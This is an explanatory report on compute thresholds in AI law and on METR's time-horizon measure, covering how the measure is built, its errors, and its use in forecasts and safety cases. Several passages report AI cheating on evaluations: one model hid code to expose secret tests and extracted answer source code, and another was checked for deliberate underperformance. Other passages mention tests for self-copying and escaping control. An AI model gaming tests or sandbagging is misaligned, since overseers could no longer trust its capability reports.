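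Her criticism of the biological threshold is harder to answer. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already used six times the threshold of 10²³ operations without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Heim and Koessler also doubt this threshold, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and nobody has established good scaling laws for them.

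Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, because the laws use them mostly to trigger reporting and testing and leave the choice of safeguards for later. This fairly describes the American order and most of the EU's duties, but it does not answer her objection that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models altogether.

### Reasoning models and distillation

Reasoning models have changed how developers spend compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. The largest addition they knew of for a language model was about 14 percent. DeepSeek then spent roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, now recommend counting all compute that directly updates the final model's parameters.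 They add that they probably would not have foreseen the shift a year earlier. The EU's definition, which includes fine-tuning, fits this change better than the 2024 advice to leave it out.

Later training is also hard to count when the model generates its own practice material. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an early example. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting the search as training increases the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the practice games depend on the current state of the model and would be of little use to another model.

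Training compute thresholds cannot cover inference compute, which users can increase after a model's release. In 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, Hooker gave this as a reason to distrust the thresholds, citing estimates that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Heim and Koessler cited the same range but expected such gains to leave the ranking of models unchanged, with the largest training runs still producing the most capable systems.

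Distillation is a more direct problem for a filter. Suppose the 4 × 10¹¹-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Producing a token takes two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model on it takes another 5 × 10²². Under Recital 111, generating synthetic data counts towards the total, so the small model's total is about 8.5 × 10²³. Erben and colleagues would generally leave out text that other developers could reuse, which reduces the total to 5 × 10²². Neither method includes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model, so the small one stays well below 10²⁵ however much it has learned. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but only after somebody noticed what it can do. California's definition depends on compute alone, so it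 has no such fallback.

Compute may also be easier to hide than its defenders suggested. Cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses, and Heim and Koessler counted this as an advantage. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to obtain records of this use. They think regulators could do little to detect undeclared training runs without new laws or international agreements, though a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would be a reason to investigate.

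### The EU's unfinished review

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year or having it adjust automatically, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

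Hooker had also asked for a threshold that adjusts itself, but hers would use an index of several measures and apply scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. She compares it to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages. Her index would probably catch more small but capable models than a FLOP count. But developers could not tell before training whether a model would qualify, and that advance knowledge is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

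The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and ranked other work on the systemic-risk criteria lower, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act that summer, but the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July keeps the systemic-risk threshold that negotiators agreed on in 2023. That threshold still applied when the Commission gained the power to impose fines six days later.

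California's Senate Bill 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

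## Time horizons: how METR measures AI by the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon measures what a finished AI system can do, unlike compute thresholds, which measure the computation used to train it. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has the system attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length, measured by how long it takes people, at which the system succeeds half the time.

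### From t-AGI to a measurement

The idea came from forecasting. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested replacing the question of when AGI will arrive with a series of smaller ones. He called a system a t-AGI if it beats, on most cognitive tasks, most human experts who are given time t per task. One-minute AGI might then arrive years before one-month AGI, and forecasters could predict a date for each.

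Nobody could test this directly, because there is no list of most cognitive tasks or of how long experts take to do them. In 2023, METR tested whether AI agents (language models with tools for acting on a computer) could do what they would need to survive without human help, such as getting money and copying themselves to other machines. The results were a list of passes and failures with no common scale, so nobody could extrapolate from them.

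Kwa, West and colleagues combined the two in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). They credit Ngo with the proposal and note similar concepts in the work of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to predict human completion times from model performance, gives the same history. Because human working time is expensive to measure, the citation is good evidence that a forecaster's idea shaped the test.

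METR's measure is much narrower than Ngo's. It covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it requires success half the time, so a five-hour horizon does not make a system a five-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. The measure also differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes feedback during training.

Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that would last, so they measured tasks by how long they take humans, which can range from seconds to years. Benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer separated one model from another. No single benchmark could compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, because any question hard enough to test Claude was hopeless for GPT-2.

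### Timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from METR's HCAST collection, mostly software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which take people one to 30 seconds, so that they could measure models from before 2023.

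One of METR's shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, when one of them is called "run.sh". Finding a fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. People and AI agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and a program scores the result.

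METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asked them to finish tasks as fast as they could. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* compares the method to time-and-motion studies of workers and reports that METR paid extra for speed or success. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. In the rest, people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours.

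METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

### From pass rates to a horizon

Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. RE-Bench tasks have continuous scores, so an attempt passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

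Success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in success rates. They fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to each agent's results:

success = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. The logarithms make the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from eight to sixteen.

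Suppose β is 0.6 and h is five hours. On a ten-hour task, one doubling longer, the predicted success rate is logistic(−0.6), or 35 percent. On a 20-hour task it is 23 percent. Since logistic(x) reaches 0.8 when x is 1.386, the 80 percent horizon is 1.386 / 0.6, or 2.31, doublings below five hours, which is almost exactly one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

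In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each further minute of work, much as a radioactive atom has of decaying. If so, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 1.6 hours in the example. The measured gap is wider because agents fail short tasks more often than they would at a constant rate.

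In the example, the logistic curve would put the 99 percent horizon at about a minute and a half. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors explained in a note for METR that measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2 percent were broken, no model could reach 99 percent and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

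METR spends much of its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, correcting misreadings. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For METR, a 1,000-hour task is work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count, because a thousand people could do them at once.

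### The trend over release dates

Kwa and colleagues then plotted each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was 110 minutes. According to the fitted line, horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizons doubled every 204 days.

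Transcripts of failed runs give some idea of what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating an action that had not worked. The later o1 did so in only two of 32, although it more often gave up too early. Both agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

o3 was already above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, which it described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It had 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more had gone from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 lost 35 and 57 percent of their horizons and GPT-5 gained 55 percent. Because older models went down and newer ones went up, recent growth looked steeper.

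| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Time from 5 to 167 hours at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (older models keep their first estimates) | 33 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 15 months |

The last column uses the milestone that Kwa and colleagues chose, a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, so reaching a month requires a 33-fold increase, or just over five doublings. Counting from that release, the horizon would reach a month in August 2028 on the trend since 2019, in September 2027 on the trend since 2023, and in February 2027 on the trend since 2024. The original paper, based on less data, gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

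### A suite too easy for its subjects

METR's first published horizon for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by redrawing the tasks at random thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. If an agent passes nearly everything, a handful of the longest tasks determine where its curve crosses one half, so the horizon changes a great deal depending on which of them are drawn. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The larger suite helped only briefly, narrowing the interval for Opus 4.5 to between about 3 and 12 hours.

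Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the leading model would have a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

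Cheating made time horizons harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR (2026) reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) instead used five difficult tasks related to AI research. In one, the model competes to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

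In November 2026, METR updated its time horizon work with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a work month in two doublings, or a little over seven months. But METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite rather than measuring them.

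### Errors that move the whole line

METR's January note describes the slope of the trend, and the date when it reaches month-long tasks, as the paper's most important results, ahead of any particular model's horizon. That emphasis is acceptable for forecasting, but a company that wants to know whether its latest model has reached a capability threshold needs that model's horizon, which is the weaker result.

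If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line without changing its slope, and the forecast date moves later in proportion to the logarithm of the error. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the original rate and ten months at 89 days per doubling. The full confidence interval for Opus 4.5 matters less. At 131 days per doubling, its lower end delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about six months, and its upper end brings it forward by about nine. Using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 changes the date by 18 months.

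Horizon length varies most between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had poor visual perception. An agent with a five-hour software horizon would have a computer-use horizon of three to eight minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains it studied, so the domains differ mainly in horizon length rather than growth rate. At seven months per doubling, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter means a lag of three to four years.

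Even within software, METR's tasks are neater than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear instructions. Employees, by contrast, rely on past conversations and already know the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon based on newcomers' times therefore corresponds to between 17 minutes and an hour of work by someone who knows the project.

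Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had examined this too, by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, which again suggests that the problem affects the level of the time horizon rather than its growth rate. None of METR's tasks is as messy as an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

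The choice of whom to time has a smaller effect. METR's testers are skilled, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster, so timing them would make every task look shorter. METR also ignores failed attempts, although someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

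The logistic curve itself is another source of error. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so an agent that occasionally fails one flattens the fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task. A March 2026 note from METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons with every failure on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the record was strictly better, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

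Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raises the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty term that flattened all the curves. Removing it in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. Most of these corrections would make the newest models look somewhat weaker at the 50 percent level, but the corrections are small compared with the confidence intervals.

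### Errors that tilt it

A bias changes the slope if it grows with the length of the tasks or with time. The human task times could contain such a bias, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. The March note calculates that 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Some of the tasks listed as the longest are probably there only because somebody overestimated them. If so, the newest models have passed shorter tasks than METR thinks, and part of the recent acceleration comes from errors in the estimates. According to the note, correcting for the noise might lower the top horizons by 30 percent, but any reduction from zero to 60 percent is possible.

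ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. A task recorded at eight hours might take the usual tester 16, so a model that can do it would be one doubling ahead of what the chart shows. He could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

Neither bias is likely to overturn the long-run trend. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about 13 times. If the longest tasks are half as long as METR estimates, there were 12 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 8 percent longer. The same error would affect the recent trend more. On the newer suite, GPT-4o in May 2024 had a horizon of about five minutes, only six doublings below Opus 4.5, so the true doubling time would be 20 percent longer.

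Measuring the long tasks properly would settle much of this, but it would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. The method in *BRIDGE* would be far cheaper, because it infers human times from how difficult models find the tasks. But a horizon based on those times would assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is part of what METR needs to show.

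Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that relation on METR's data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the same answers. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

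Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, leading models crossed the flat stretch, and this may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. The flat stretch can't explain the later growth, which was entirely above it. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every hundred days.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) questions what this growth means, because no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from 50 hours to 100. This is a sound objection to the claim that "AI is improving exponentially". It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when agents will complete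 month-long tasks of METR's kind, which only requires the trend to continue.

Whether the trend continues depends partly on how companies train their models, and the worry is that they train on tasks much like METR's. About 15 percent of the suite is public. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while for other models the difference was generally within 5 to 10 percent. The drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from the RE-Bench problems, one of which it passed every time and its predecessor had never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The March note describes the scores as likely legitimate and suggests that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

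Companies can also train on tasks similar to METR's without using METR's own. Any task that a program can grade can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. METR acknowledges in its January note that it would have to write gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' training material to avoid overestimating real-world ability. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast growth will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' computing and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

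If models are improving faster on gradable tasks than on other work, the gap between METR's chart and ordinary jobs should widen over time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it has. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI to compare real 80 percent horizons with estimates extrapolated from METR's. Faisal gives the real horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

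A constant gap of 33 times would lower the line by five doublings without changing its slope, but a gap that triples in a few months would mean the slope is wrong for real work. A few months of data can't establish that. Naam also had to convert scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons. And employees may give AI harder work as they come to trust it, which would hold down the success rate even while the models improve.

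Kinniment and colleagues included some work that no program can grade, such as designing new AI evaluations, and had METR's researchers judge the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", but nobody can calculate a doubling time from ratings like these.

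## How forecasters, companies and governments used time horizons

METR published its trend line in March 2025, and within two months forecasters were extending it to predict when AI would take over programming. Anthropic had started rating tasks in expert working hours before that. The company dates each version of its safety policy and lists the changes, so the policy is a good place to check who influenced whom.

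### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic added a checkpoint to its policy in October 2024, five months before the trend paper. A model would reach it by completing, without help, "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks", with the hours based on how long a human expert would need. If a model could not do such tasks, Anthropic would rule out the danger that it could automate a junior researcher's job. Once a model could do them, the company would test directly whether it could automate that job, share an update on the company's progress, and aim to have stronger security against theft in place or nearly so.

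The range of hours was already in the first version of the policy, from September 2023. Anthropic planned to test models on simpler precursors of surviving and copying themselves without human help, and each task was supposed to take an expert "roughly 2–8 hours". ARC Evals, now METR, advised on the tests, and Anthropic intended to work with it to check that the tasks were that long. The checkpoint therefore cannot have come from the trend paper. It is more likely that evaluators were already grading tasks by expert hours and that METR later turned the practice into a scale. Ngo also proposed t-AGI in 2023, so the dates do not show whether forecasters or evaluators used the unit first.

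The 2023 test and METR's horizon also both use a 50 percent threshold, but they apply it differently. Anthropic would count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the model would reach the threshold by passing half the tasks. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each try would pass about half the tasks, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is 0.52. METR's horizon requires success on half of all attempts. Anthropic chose the looser rule because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. Its test would have given a warning well before a model reached a two-hour horizon by METR's measure.

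Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model passed the checkpoint. Its 2024 policy called only for more testing, because Anthropic had decided that models with this level of ability did not need the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, two months after METR's paper, Anthropic kept the checkpoint and its wording.

METR estimates that leading models entered the 2–8 hour range in the second half of 2025, with GPT-5 at a little over two hours and Claude Opus 4.5 at about five. Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains neither the checkpoint nor any time horizon. A test that rules out a danger is useful only while models fail it, because a pass doesn't show how close they are to the ability that worried the company.

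### Arguments that a model is not yet dangerous

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists a data deduplication task from METR among its autonomy evaluations. The others include the harder part of a public programming benchmark and Anthropic's own research problems, such as training a language model.

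METR's time horizon played a larger part in the case for OpenAI's models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as assessing whether that model, or models soon to follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. A short horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well, so METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

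Three months later METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's new coding model, and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR called this "on-trend" and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 in terms of the dangers of automated AI research and of models copying themselves and escaping control. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. OpenAI placed METR's evaluation in the AI self-improvement section of its system card, after five other tests.

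METR's conclusion covered further development as well as the finished model, so METR extrapolated the horizon six months ahead, making the forecasting trend a premise in a safety argument. At the 109-day doubling time METR had found for models since 2024, six months would raise the central estimate to between eight and nine hours and the top of the range to between 18 and 19 hours. A cautious evaluator should use the top of the range. Someone also has to decide how long a horizon would be dangerous, because that can't be determined from the trend.

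In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the report and adds METR's own time-horizon estimates for four Claude models as outside evidence.

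Sixteen colleagues can judge things that no automatic test covers, such as whether a model chooses sensible experiments, but they work for the company whose model they are judging. METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came from outsiders and could be compared with estimates for earlier models, but it was extremely imprecise by then. Neither the colleagues' judgments nor METR's estimate could replace a test that the model still failed.

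METR can directly influence company policy. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that it continued to help AI companies write their safety policies and that its staff contributed to two evaluation standards. But the clearest use of human hours in a company's policy came before the trend paper and later disappeared. Time horizons have mattered more as evidence in individual assessments than as fixed thresholds.

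### From a trend to a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) accompanied a widely read scenario about how AI might develop over the following years. It predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. The forecasters expected a superhuman coder to speed up AI research considerably, so errors in this date affect everything later in the scenario. In May 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, moved his own dates somewhat later in response to feedback.

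The same group replaced the forecast that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding (an "automated coder") about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The date is most sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes g times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

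D × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g) months.

If g is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the answer is n × D. If g is below 1, growth is faster than exponential. The AI Futures model measures progress in effective compute rather than months, but a simplified example in months shows the problem. Suppose the horizon is five hours today and the next doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 40 hours (3 doublings) | Time to 2.5 working years (10 doublings) | Time to 80 working years (15 doublings) |
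|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 11 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 13 months | 64 months | 127 months |

After three doublings, the three assumptions are only about a month apart. A factor-of-two error in a single horizon, which is normal for METR's estimates, equals four months of growth. A year of data is therefore not enough to tell which row is right, although the rows end up almost eight years apart.

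METR reported in a January 2026 note that changing this one parameter can move the AI Futures model's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A reader who set it to 1, which assumes plain exponential growth, got 2042.

AI Futures Project argues for values below 1. If an AI system eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and a curve can reach infinity by a particular date only if it grows faster than any exponential. A physicist among its readers objected that such curves are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right default. METR accepts in its note that there is a good argument for faster growth eventually, but adds that there is little data on how much faster. The argument about infinity also doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. A trend could stay exponential for another ten years and accelerate only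 then, which would be consistent with the argument but give a much later date.

Even at METR, one forecaster chose an input other than time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a range of 2028 to 2049 for the automated coder. Its author suspects that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine the growth parameter, and prefers rough estimates of uplift, which is how much more people get done with AI than without it. Another forecaster doubted that uplift could be measured much more precisely than time horizon. The simpler model does, however, avoid the difficulty of defining an 80-year software task.

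### One programme behind many forecasts

Ngo's suggestion for forecasting AGI helped inspire METR's measure, and forecasters then used METR's results to make new predictions about AGI. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 update, uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months to derive a median estimate of three years until AGI. At that pace, models would reach six-month horizons by early 2028, which its author thinks would be enough to about double the speed of AI companies' research.

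The forecasts can still be valid despite this circularity. Models pass or fail METR's tasks regardless of what Ngo or anyone else predicted, so the results could have contradicted the forecasters. But readers may count several forecasts as separate confirmation when all of them use the same measurements. The choice of tasks is also less independent of forecasters' expectations than the scores are. Forecasters who expect automated programming to transform AI research look for data on programming, and METR's suite consists largely of software tasks. If progress in some other field mattered more, neither the measure nor the forecasts that use it would reflect that progress.

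Costa's audit, which found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, shows how far the public record depends on METR. The audit began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa froze the evidence on 12 August 2026 and recorded 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections to benchmarks. METR's time horizon work supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative findings among them, or 73 percent. Costa also calculates the effective number of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the sources' squared shares. It comes to 1.85, so the record is about as diverse as one with two equal sources.

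METR's share depends on how the findings are counted. METR reports a horizon at 50 percent success and another at 80 percent for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 findings. Both horizons for a system come from the same fitted curve. Counting one finding per system would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent. METR would still be the largest source by far, and an error in its method would affect most of the evidence.

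Costa then compared METR's first task suite with the larger one that replaced it, using seven systems that had taken both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A difference that large can change a forecast. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. Dividing 109 by 1.206 gives 90, so changing the tasks could account for nearly all of the apparent acceleration. The comparison cannot show which suite is closer to the truth, and seven systems are very few. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference between the suites would take about 31.

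Costa recommends that every dated forecast specify the version of the test, the software around the model and the computing the model was allowed to use. Costa also recommends that forecasters check their method against past data, including periods when the test changed. The shift from 109 to 89 days is a good reason to adopt these modest recommendations.

### Background for governments

Governments have used time horizons mainly to describe progress. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for about 30 governments, includes METR's trend in its discussion of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute makes its own estimates for hacking. In December 2025 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.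 According to Costa, it instead estimated ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing, and controlled the agent software and the amount of text the model could generate.

None of the laws with compute thresholds uses a time horizon as a trigger. The EU's Code of Practice gives time as an example of a trigger for testing, but this means calendar time. A horizon could still enter the law indirectly. If a large developer defined a catastrophic-risk threshold in expert hours, California's Senate Bill 53 would require it to publish that threshold.

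Legislators have good reasons not to base legal thresholds on time horizons. Unlike training compute, a horizon is unknown until there is a model to test. The range of uncertainty around the result may also include the threshold. If the law had set a threshold of two hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not have been classified with confidence, because its range was 75 to 350 minutes. Regulators would also depend on a private organisation's test tasks, most of which must stay secret so that companies cannot train on them.

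### The comparison with Moore's law

Some people in AI safety think METR's chart may be speeding up the progress it measures. They compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said in 2000 that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up.

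Investors were among the most influential readers of METR's time-horizon chart. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the one exponential to bet on. Extrapolating from METR's seven-month doubling time, they projected that agents could reliably do a year of expert work by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. An evaluator who had written one of METR's tasks objected to the chart, arguing that such attention probably brought more money into AI while the public learned little it could use. By contrast, a test of how easily people can monitor a model at least implies a direction developers should take.

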